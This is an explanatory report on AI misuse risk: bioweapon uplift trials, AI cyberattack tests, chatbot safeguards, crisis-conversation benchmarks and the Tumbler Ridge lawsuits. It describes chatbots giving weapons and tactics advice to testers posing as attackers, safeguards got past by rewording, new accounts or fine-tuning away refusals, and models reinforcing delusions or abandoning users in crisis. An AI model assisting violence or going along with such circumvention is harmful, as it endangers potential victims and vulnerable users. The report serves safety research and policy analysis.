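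The trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the beginners without AI mastered a basic skill that the organisers had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor, which supports Jia and colleagues. But very few people completed the core tasks, so mastering one basic skill is not enough. An attacker, however, would have more than eight weeks and could practise after a failure if nobody noticed.

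By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a 2026 post by one of the trial's authors for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The trial found little sign that beginners could do expert work, although many people had taken scores like that to mean they soon would. Assuming that a result from mid-2025 still holds for much better models would be just as much of a mistake.

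### How small gains could add up

Even a gain of 1.4 times could matter. An attack has several stages, and the attacker must succeed at every one, so small gains at each stage could multiply.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has five independent stages and the attacker has a 30% chance of getting through each. The chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If AI makes success at each stage 1.4 times as likely, the chance per stage rises to 42% and the chance of completing all five rises to 1.3%, more than five times as high. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the trial's interval.

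| Effect of AI on each stage | Chance per stage | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times as likely (bottom of the interval) | 22% | 0.05% |
| No effect | 30% | 0.24% |
| 1.4 times as likely (central estimate) | 42% | 1.3% |
| 2.62 times as likely (top of the interval) | 79% | 30% |

The same evidence is therefore compatible with AI dividing the attacker's chances by about five or multiplying them by more than a hundred. Both figures come from the most extreme readings of the trial, which assume that AI has the same unusual effect at every stage. Still, the table shows that we can learn little from the trial about a whole attack.

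Real stages are not independent, which usually makes the gain smaller. A person who does well at one stage is likely to do well at others, because care and persistence help at most of them. In the extreme case, the same 30% of people would get through every stage without AI and 42% would with it, so the overall gain would be only 1.4 times.

Hong and colleagues also estimated an effect of 1.32 times on the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Three independent gains of 1.42 times would have multiplied to about 2.9. The comparison is rough because 1.42 is a prediction for a typical new task, but it doesn't suggest that the gains compounded.

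AI may also help very little with some stages, such as getting materials without attracting attention, and these stages limit the whole attempt. Forecasters seem to expect something like this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they thought that if a repeat of the trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely.

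### Why AI companies took precautions before the evidence was clear

In July 2025, while the laboratory trial was still running, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as the company's first model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defines this level as the ability to give a novice with some relevant technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The company said at the time that it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

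Anthropic had taken a similar step two months earlier with Claude Opus 4. It later explained that its models' test results had improved to the point where it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education who tried to develop such weapons.

These decisions are consistent with the trial. The trial tested whether there was enough evidence to show that AI helps, while the companies needed enough evidence to be confident that it doesn't. Thin evidence can be too weak to support either conclusion. Too little caution is also the worse mistake, because it might let an attacker kill a great many people, whereas too much would deny some biologists useful answers.

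OpenAI's definition also uses a different baseline from the trial. It compares a model with the tools people had in 2021, while participants without AI in the trial had the internet of 2025. A model could therefore count as "High" even if it added little to what anyone can now find with a search engine. The companies also have to consider the most capable user they can reasonably imagine, who may be much better at questioning a chatbot than the average student in the trial.

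A "High" label therefore shouldn't count as proof of uplift. The companies also have a stake in the result. They can promote a model's abilities by calling it dangerously capable, but finding that it has crossed a threshold can delay its release or make the release more expensive. Outsiders can't tell which incentive matters more in a given case.

By 2026 the companies were no longer worried only about beginners. Anthropic uses two levels for the help a model can give with chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for existing weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and said that without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

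That is a stronger claim than "we cannot rule it out", and it concerns more dangerous people. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model's successor, the general-use version has additional safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

Some independent scientists are less worried about chatbots. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, told the *New York Times* that the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk was "relatively limited", according to a Greek-language report on enikos.gr. He is more concerned about specialised models that learn directly from genetic data, some of which can already design viruses that do not exist in nature.

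Others think the chatbots themselves have increased the risk. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites a consensus statement in which international experts warned that advances in AI are reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse. The same report acknowledges that the evidence on catastrophic risks comes mainly from capability tests and expert assessments. There are few real events to learn from, so experts can disagree about the danger even when they agree on the test results.

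### Could a cyberattack kill thousands?

AI's ability to help an attacker is much clearer in cyberattacks, where it can often do the work itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models by having them attack simulated networks. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In May it reported that a newer version of the model had also completed an attack on a simulation of a power plant's industrial controls.

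These ranges had no defenders, so the results don't show that a model could break into a well-protected organisation. But in September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The company's 2025 framework reserves this level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

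AI is helping ordinary attackers too. Anthropic said in September 2026 that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills, and that even a lone individual can create threats that would not have been possible a year earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). This is the company's own account of misuse on its service, but it is consistent with the results from the ranges. AI probably gives untrained people more uplift in cyberattacks than in any other kind of attack.

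Even so, cyberattacks have killed very few people. Most attackers want money or secrets, and killing people doesn't help them get either. Those who want to cause physical damage have to do it through equipment that usually has safety mechanisms and human operators. When hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, staff restored it within hours by operating switches by hand, and no one is known to have died.

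Hospitals are more vulnerable, because a delay of a few hours can kill a patient. In ransomware attacks, criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment. The health policy researchers McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated that from 2016 to 2021 such attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. The deaths were spread over many attacks, and doctors could rarely have linked any one of them to a computer crime.

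If AI makes cyberattacks on hospitals much more common, the most likely result is a few additional deaths at each of many hospitals, adding up to mass harm. To kill thousands, a single cyberattack would probably have to disable essential services over a wide area, in a way engineers couldn't quickly repair, for long enough that generators ran out of fuel and hospitals couldn't move their patients.

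This record is less reassuring than it looks because it mostly describes criminals and governments. Governments have had the skill to do more damage but also reasons to hold back, including fear of retaliation. People who want to kill as many as possible have generally lacked that skill, and AI could give it to them. They would still need detailed knowledge of a particular power grid or water system, and its operators can use AI to find and fix weaknesses first.

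### Chemical weapons and drones

Chemical weapons don't spread from one victim to another, so killing more people takes more of the chemical and a way to deliver it. This makes chemical weapons less suited than a pathogen to someone working alone. Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and large sums of money, and still killed far fewer people than it intended.

AI can propose poisonous substances. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), published in Japanese, describes an earlier experiment in which researchers reversed the purpose of a drug-discovery program, and it generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. To turn one of these molecules into a weapon, an attacker would still have to make it in quantity, survive doing so and disperse it. Many poisons were already known before AI, so help with this practical work would matter more to attackers than new ideas. OpenAI's and Anthropic's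 thresholds cover both chemical and biological weapons, but far less has been published about chemical uplift than about biological uplift.

AI could help a drone attacker mainly by letting one person control several drones at once, or by guiding them to a target without a pilot. Anthropic has found people misusing Claude to develop software for drones and missiles, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026). But a small drone can carry only a little explosive, so killing thousands of people would normally take many drones and a lot of explosive, both of which are hard to buy and store unnoticed. Armed groups and states are therefore the main concern, although one person with a few drones might cause a disaster by attacking a crowd or a hazardous site.

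### Who gains the most from AI?

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, explains that researchers used to divide the biological danger in two. Chatbots would "raise the floor" by giving novices access to existing knowledge, while specialised biological models would "raise the ceiling" by enabling experts to design worse pathogens. The distinction is blurring because AI agents that write code may be able to operate or modify the specialised tools for a user, though how much this helps still depends heavily on who the user is.

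**An untrained individual** probably gets modest help from today's AI in biology and chemistry. It can save weeks of reading and get a beginner past early obstacles, but there is no good evidence that it can enable one to build a weapon that kills thousands. Most would still fail because they lack materials, equipment or patience, or can't keep the work secret. We can be only moderately confident in this, because the evidence comes from mid-2025 models and newer ones give better advice. AI helps the same person much more with cyberattacks, although the likely harm is smaller.

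**A skilled individual** is more worrying. A trained biologist can tell good advice from bad, ask precise questions and perhaps use a laboratory without arousing suspicion. In a planning trial that Anthropic ran with Claude Mythos Preview, experts with the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for experts with only the internet. The assessors considered none of the plans fully workable. No published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experts in the laboratory. This is a serious gap because experts may be the first people whom AI enables to kill thousands.

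Real cases are hard to interpret. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company could not "assert that they intended harm". One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about a dangerous virus over several weeks. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that Anthropic estimated Claude gave this person only limited uplift, because the company's filters had restricted them to weaker models.

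According to WDBO, Anthropic has also said that its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Its assessment of Mythos 5 the following June was therefore a considerable change in about a year.

**An organised group** may be able to do the most with AI, because it can supply much of what a chatbot can't, such as money, equipment and people. It often lacks a specialist in a particular field, and an AI system might fill that gap. Anthropic's warning about "well-resourced threat actors" applies most directly to such groups. If the warning is right, the strongest 2026 models without their safeguards could help some attempts succeed that would otherwise have failed.

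Groups have weaknesses that AI doesn't remove, such as members who might talk and large purchases that leave records. States can overcome most of these problems, but they have less need of a chatbot and more to lose from using such a weapon. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis which found that limiting information and materials may stop a lone attacker, while the main defence against a state programme is deterrence. The hardest attacker to defend against is a group with enough money and skill to use AI well but no territory or population to protect from retaliation.

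## Do AI companies' safeguards stop this use?

Safeguards stop some of this use. Since 2025 the leading chatbots have become much better at answering a first message about suicide, and the filters against biological weapons are fairly strong. Questions about guns, crowds or medicines are harder to deal with because most people who ask them mean no harm.

### What each layer is for

The first safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests. After the model's initial training on a huge amount of text, its developer trains it further on examples of good and bad answers, so that it declines to help with a bombing and responds to a suicidal message with concern and a crisis line. This works best when the request is plainly harmful, but it makes a refusal likely rather than certain. Rewording or repeating a request can get a different answer, as it did several times for the Tumbler Ridge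 attacker.

Classifiers are separate programs that read the user's message, the model's reply or both, and can block an answer. They suit topics that a developer can describe in advance, such as how to make a nerve agent. A user who overcomes the chatbot's own refusals still has to get past the classifiers. Anthropic also uses classifiers to recognise signs of crisis and show the user where to find support, according to Axios' *Study* (2026).

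A company can also limit who may use its strongest models, or give the public a version that won't do certain work. Because of such limits, one of the scientists in Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure about the use of Claude could reach only weaker models. These limits are meant for specialised requests, such as those in advanced virology, where the few legitimate users can prove who they are. They don't help when any model can answer the question.

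Account bans are meant for people whose intent to cause harm becomes clear over many conversations. Unless the company also alerts the police, a banned user of a free service can sign up again.

When one layer of safeguards fails, another can still work. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) describes how Slingshot, which makes the therapy chatbot Ash, examined 20,000 real conversations. Clinicians found 80 high-risk conversations that Ash's classifier had missed, but the chatbot had responded appropriately in 77 of them. Slingshot was studying its own product, and the clinicians saw only conversations that another AI system had flagged, so the study didn't count high-risk conversations that both that system and the classifier missed.

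### Innocent questions

Hunters ask about rifles, event organisers ask when a square is busiest, and carers ask how much of a medicine is safe, so one such question gives a safeguard almost no evidence of the user's intent. The reason for asking may be clear only from what the user wrote an hour earlier, or in another conversation last month.

A chatbot normally receives the whole current conversation with each new message, so it could connect details from different messages, but it often doesn't. Common Sense Media (2025), an American organisation that reviews technology for families, found that chatbots missed warning signs scattered through teenagers' conversations and got sidetracked by minor details. The testing company mpathic found a similar problem in six leading models, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). The models mostly avoided dangerous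 answers about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or developed slowly. The chief executive of mpathic, the psychologist Grin Lord, told GeekWire that most people never say outright that they are at risk but show it in their behaviour over time.

Harmful use is harder to detect when it is spread over separate sessions. Unless the product has a memory, the model has no access to earlier ones. The company's records still link the sessions to one account, but looking for patterns in them means monitoring what people confide over months, and many users with nothing to hide would object.

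### Tests of violent planning

On 14 April 2026, a Mother Jones journalist who has investigated mass shootings for 14 years tested ChatGPT by posing as someone preparing for one. On his first free account, it answered some harmless-looking questions about firearms training but became cautious when he hinted that he would not be shooting at a range. He set up another free account in about a minute and began with similar questions. This time, in a conversation of about 20 minutes, ChatGPT gave him extensive advice on weapons and tactics and plenty of encouragement. He mentioned past school massacres and the possibility of police shooting back, but never said directly that he planned to kill anyone. The safeguards later took effect again, failed once when he gave an innocent reason for asking, and then mostly worked.

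ChatGPT's safeguards were erratic in this test, since the same man got opposite results from similar openings a few minutes apart. But one person's conversations on one day are too few to estimate how often ChatGPT fails. He also used voice mode, which may behave differently from the text version. OpenAI declined to answer his questions about the test and said it had already strengthened its safeguards.

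A threat assessment expert who reviewed the full exchange for the magazine said that young attackers are often deeply ambivalent, and that almost nothing in ChatGPT's replies addressed that ambivalence. If he is right, a flat refusal is only slightly better than compliance for such a person, and asking what is wrong might help more than either.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran a more systematic test with CNN in November and December 2025. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and took ten popular chatbots through 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and the bombing of synagogues. Eight of the ten were willing to help. On average the chatbots enabled violence three-quarters of the time and discouraged it in 12% of cases, according to the Irish Examiner's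 *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*

Results like these go out of date quickly because companies replace their models every few months. But the chatbots differed widely when they were tested. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers. Since one chatbot could do that in late 2025, the technology probably allowed the others to do it too.

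Some developers may not want strong safeguards. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, a newsletter article, describes a study of how chatbots respond to extremist views. About one in 30 answers from mainstream systems was higher-risk, compared with 162 of 180 from Arya, the chatbot of the social network Gab. These figures concern agreement with a user's beliefs, so they are not comparable with the rates at which chatbots help attackers. Still, a user whom one product turns away can easily find another.

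### Tests with people in crisis

In a study published in October 2025, general-purpose chatbots failed to refer simulated teenagers to a helpline or similar service in about a quarter of conversations, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*. Less than a year later, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reported on 2,550 scripted conversations in which suicidal thoughts were disclosed to 17 chatbots. The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of them. The two studies used different scripts, so comparing them doesn't show how much chatbots improved.

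Transluce, a non-profit in San Francisco, also found progress. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic, and scored the models on 14 kinds of behaviour. To make the simulated users more lifelike, OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats, but not the chats themselves. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that the study covered 77 model variants and that current ones almost never explicitly encouraged suicide. Earlier models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions in up to 82% of simulated chats.

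Most models still helped too readily with tasks such as writing a farewell note or a story about the user's own death, even when the user's distress should have been obvious. Axios notes that single replies increasingly contained both an expression of concern and the harmful material. This is an improvement, since an older model might have supplied the material alone, but adding a hotline number to a farewell note may not change much.

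The paper on a chatbot test by Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, supports a milder conclusion than two news reports suggested. TIME covered the test in October 2026 under the headline *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026). UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help* summarised the result as a failure to offer useful resources in about 35% of test dialogues.

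In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had clinicians and crisis counsellors write the user's side of 718 conversations and decide what a good reply to each should contain. Three AI judges, whose verdicts the researchers checked against clinicians', then marked the replies of 25 models. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one recommended step towards help. For example, it might have named a general crisis service instead of the particular one recommended. The researchers examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that the model never offered a route to human help in only 5.5% of them, which works out at about 2% of all conversations where the model fully recognised the crisis.

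The models did worse at what a good counsellor does after recognising the danger. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation down. Overall, the median model scored 71.4% and the best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. The ranking deserves some suspicion because Meta, whose models took the top three places, bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. A different panel of judges produced almost the same order, but long replies tended to score higher, and adjusting for length moved Muse Spark 1.2 down to seventh.

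A good first reply is also not much use if the person turns the help down, as people in crisis often do. Nepal and colleagues had their simulated user decline help up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending it after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals. In all five product lines with an older and a newer version, the newer one stopped sooner. Chatbots that stopped sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which is close to the isolation that the families allege in their lawsuits.

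How often a chatbot repeats a referral is a poor measure of care on its own, however. The Claude models seldom repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply to a user who refused help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies once the user had changed the subject. Suicide prevention courses teach people to find out what is stopping the person from getting help, but only 2.0% of the replies that urged outside help asked about this. Nobody has yet tested which approach leads more real people to seek help.

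Most of these conversations were short, while the worst alleged harms developed over weeks. Rein and colleagues also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers pushed one of Google's cheaper models towards bad behaviour. The model broke at least one safety rule in 18 of them, most often through sycophancy. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested 15 models over 30 simulated days, with one message a day from an isolated, sleepless man drifting into psychosis. Fourteen models answered every message, and the other ended the conversation on the last day. A person in that state may need someone to challenge his beliefs, so continuing to answer isn't necessarily wrong, but it left the content of the answers as his only safeguard.

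Chatbots still seem to do worst with users who have psychosis or mania. In a *Nature Medicine* audit of nine chatbots, concerning behaviour was most common with simulated users who had one of these conditions, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. Simulated patients may be simpler than real ones, so Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built a test from the transcripts of people who reported being harmed. It shows how a model would continue a conversation that has already gone wrong.

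### Why biological weapons are easier to guard

Anthropic introduced much stronger protection against chemical and biological weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The main protection is a set of classifiers trained from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. In a test Anthropic published early that year, attempts to bypass safeguards succeeded 86% of the time against a model without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time against one with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by only 0.38 percentage points. But when Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version, four people got through all eight levels within a week, one of them using the same method on every level.

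No company has published comparable results for ordinary violence, in large part because legitimate requests are harder to tell apart from harmful ones. Few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, the technical vocabulary rarely comes up by accident, and most people with a good reason to ask work for institutions that can vouch for them. Anthropic can exempt these users after checking who they are, but it would be impractical to vet everyone who asks about a hunting rifle.

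Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the innocent conversations on its topic. It would block 1,000 of 100,000 weekly conversations about advanced virology, but a million of 100 million about guns, medicines, crowds or death, including some with people looking for help.

A filter that sometimes fails can still badly obstruct someone trying to make a biological weapon while barely slowing a gunman. Making the weapon with a chatbot's help would probably take many good answers over a long period, and each request gives the company another chance to notice. A gunman may need one answer, or none. The higher possible death toll also justifies more inconvenience for people asking about biology than most would accept for questions about shotguns.

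### Open-weight models

Most of these layers are absent when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer. There is no account to ban, no company sees the conversation, and the user can leave out the classifiers. The model still comes with its trained refusals, but the user can remove them with further training. In 2023, researchers undid the safety training of one version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model lost little of its ability.

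Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. By that estimate, open models had caught up before the end of 2025 with the version of ChatGPT that answered the Florida State gunman. Even a much longer lag would make little difference for ordinary violence.

The lag matters more in biology. If the lag held, an open model with the general ability of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic placed at its CB-1 level in June 2026, would have appeared around October. That model might be worse at biology, since Epoch's estimate covers overall performance, but a developer who relies on filters and bans to contain a dangerous ability should assume that these measures will delay its spread by months rather than years.

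So far, the safeguards on the big commercial products apply to the people most likely to harm themselves or others. At least four of the five attackers in the known cases used ChatGPT. Running a very strong model at home takes expensive hardware and some skill, and a person in crisis is likely to use whatever is already on their phone.

People who are suicidal also rarely try to remove a model's safeguards, so an open model's default behavior can protect them. Test results for open models are mixed. Llama 4 Maverick came last in Scale AI's test, with 41.2%, and often failed to detect that the user was in crisis. Muse Glimmer, another of Meta's open-weight models, came third with 80.6%. In the study by Nepal and colleagues, the typical open-weight model stopped recommending help sooner than the typical flagship, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

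There are good reasons to release models openly. A hospital can analyse patients' records without sending them to an AI company, and independent researchers can study how a model works and test better safeguards. Small firms and poorer countries depend less on a few suppliers. An open model also can't change overnight for all its users, as GPT-4o did in April 2025, though for the same reason its developer can't fix every copy when someone finds a fault.

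Developers can't recall an open model, so the useful precautions come before release. One is to remove dangerous material from the text the model learns from. A 2025 experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, did this for hazardous biology. The resulting models resisted extensive retraining on the missing subject and lost little ability elsewhere, although they could still use dangerous information that a user pasted in. Filtering would not work for ordinary violence, because a model that knew nothing about guns, knives, crowds and medicines would be useless for much else. Developers can also test how dangerous a model could become if an attacker retrained it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it deliberately trained one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it fell short of the company's "High" level.

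### The cost of refusing too much

Making models refuse far more would have a downside, because it would turn suicidal people away just after they had told someone the truth. Rein and colleagues found that one model returned nothing in 7.5% of their conversations because of a filter. The filter fired in 34.2% of conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that rewards refusal would have scored all of these empty responses as successes.

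Roughly 1.35 million ChatGPT users may show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. A filter that blocked replies to 1% of them would affect 13,500 people. Some would turn to a friend, which might be better for them. Others would try a companion chatbot, and in the study of simulated teenagers, companion chatbots did worse than general-purpose ones on all five measures.

The refusals that held back some of RAND's mock attackers can also hinder legitimate researchers, such as a scientist working on a vaccine. Companies can solve much of this problem for people at recognised institutions by vetting them. Vetting helps less for students, or for scientists in countries where the company can't check credentials.

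Fiction may be the hardest case for safeguards. Crime writers have to write about murder, and people who have lost someone to suicide, or survived an attempt, sometimes write about it to make sense of what happened. Transluce's results show that a suicidal user can make much the same request. Refusing all such requests would fail the writers and probably not help the person in danger, who could write the scene alone. A chatbot could instead check how the user is doing before continuing and take the answer into account, which would require only a short reply from a novelist.

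## Should AI companies warn the police about dangerous users?

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who eight months later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. She had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the account, and some of them urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The managers banned her but did not contact the police, because they judged that the account did not meet OpenAI's threshold for doing so, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

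Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, said the company has a system for catching banned users who return, but discovered this account only after her name became public (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack. *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (NPR, 2026) reports that Sam Altman apologised to the town in April 2026, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

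O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria. She dated part of this work to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have begun loosening its criteria before the attack. She doesn't mention in her letter any review of the accounts OpenAI had banned under the old criteria.

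OpenAI made only about 15 to 30 reports to the police a year at the time, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. At a meeting in the summer of 2025, staff went through about ten cases to decide which kinds to report. The investigators wanted to report far more often, while the lawyers wanted more privacy for users and worried that an unannounced police visit would distress a young person and their family. OpenAI had reported a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a shooting, but it did not report a teenager in Texas who spent hours role-playing a shooting at his own school, with a map of the building and photos of himself holding a gun. As far as the employees know, he has not hurt anyone.

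### The lawsuits

Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims filed the first seven suits in federal court in San Francisco in April 2026. Thirty more plaintiffs, including survivors and witnesses, sued around the start of September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

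The families sued in California partly because of money. Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, and the families' lawyers say that parents of a child killed in British Columbia can usually recover nothing (CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California*, 2026). The families' main claims are that OpenAI was negligent in not calling the police and that ChatGPT was a defective product.

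British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September and, like the families, accuses it of aiding and abetting the shooting. The province wants the company to help pay for a new school, among other things. It asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. It also disputes the privacy argument. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that OpenAI's privacy policy in June 2025 allowed but did not require the company to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public.

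The claim about one telephone call is hard to assess. The police already knew Van Rootselaar and had once taken guns from her home. A report from OpenAI would have added that she was describing shootings at length, which might have led to another visit or a search. The police might also have filed the report and done nothing more. The account's contents could also have directed them to the wrong place. Global News, citing Mother Jones, reports that OpenAI banned her for discussing an attack on a famous shopping mall, not a school.

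OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the families' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because the witnesses are there and the province's laws on guns, schools and mental health are at issue (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province replied in November that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). On 18 November OpenAI also argued that the court should not hold it to the standard that requires psychotherapists to warn the authorities of a patient's credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

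### Is a chatbot company like a therapist?

That standard comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. In 1969 a patient at the university's hospital in Berkeley told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out who she was. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain the man. They questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and two months later he killed her.

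American law doesn't usually require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. The court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. If a therapist concludes that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, or should have concluded it by the standards of the profession, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. California later narrowed this duty by statute. A therapist is now generally liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police.

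OpenAI has good arguments that this rule doesn't fit it. A therapist is trained to judge patients and usually meets them many times, whereas no human reads most ChatGPT conversations. In the Tumbler Ridge case, there may also have been no identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court held that the county had no duty to warn when it released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, and who then killed one.

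The comparison with therapists is closer once employees have read the conversation. By then they have assessed whether a particular user is dangerous, and some of them allegedly concluded that she was a real threat. Courts have also extended special relationships before, as in 2018, when California's Supreme Court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class. A court could therefore impose a duty that applies only after human review, without treating every chatbot as a therapist.

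If a company were liable only for dangers its staff had noticed, it could reduce its liability by monitoring users less. To prevent that, a court or legislature would probably have to require some monitoring, which would be a much bigger step than extending *Tarasoff*.

A different lawsuit, *Doe v. OpenAI*, fits the old rule better because it alleges that there were identifiable victims. A woman claims that OpenAI's system flagged her former boyfriend for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and closed his account, and that a human reviewer called this a mistake and restored the account the next day. According to extracts from the complaint in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), his chats named people he was stalking, including her, and nobody warned them. She says she then reported him to OpenAI. Police arrested him in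 January 2026 on charges that included bomb threats.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a chatbot company has a duty to warn. Judge Corley's 3 December order on the chat logs did not address the question, though she found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, an American law restricting the disclosure of electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. Even if it did apply, the law would do little to prevent a warning, since it lets providers alert the authorities to an emergency that threatens someone's life. An April ruling in the litigation over Stein-Erik Soelberg's death was also procedural. It let two suits by different estates proceed at the same time, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

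The argument over where to hold the Tumbler Ridge cases could matter because Canadian courts have never clearly adopted the *Tarasoff* duty. If British Columbia's law governs, the families may need another legal basis for their claims.

### Why most alarms would be false

Whatever the law requires, a company has to find dangerous users before it can report them. Suppose 1.2 billion people use chatbots and 1,000 of them are planning an attack. A detector that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 other users would flag 900 people who are planning an attack and about 120,000 who are not. If companies reported all of them to the police, fewer than 1% of the reports would be about real planners.

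OpenAI therefore screens conversations in several stages. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag conversations, trained reviewers who read them in context, and a deeper investigation of the few that look serious. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewers escalate 80% of the real planners and clear 99% of the others. Suppose also that investigators, by checking users' earlier sessions, keep 90% of the remaining planners and clear 90% of the remaining innocent users.

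| Stage | Planners still flagged | Others still flagged | Share of flags that are right | Planners missed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated detector | 900 | 120,000 | 0.7% | 100 |
| After human review | 720 | 1,200 | 38% | 280 |
| After checking earlier sessions | 648 | 120 | 84% | 352 |

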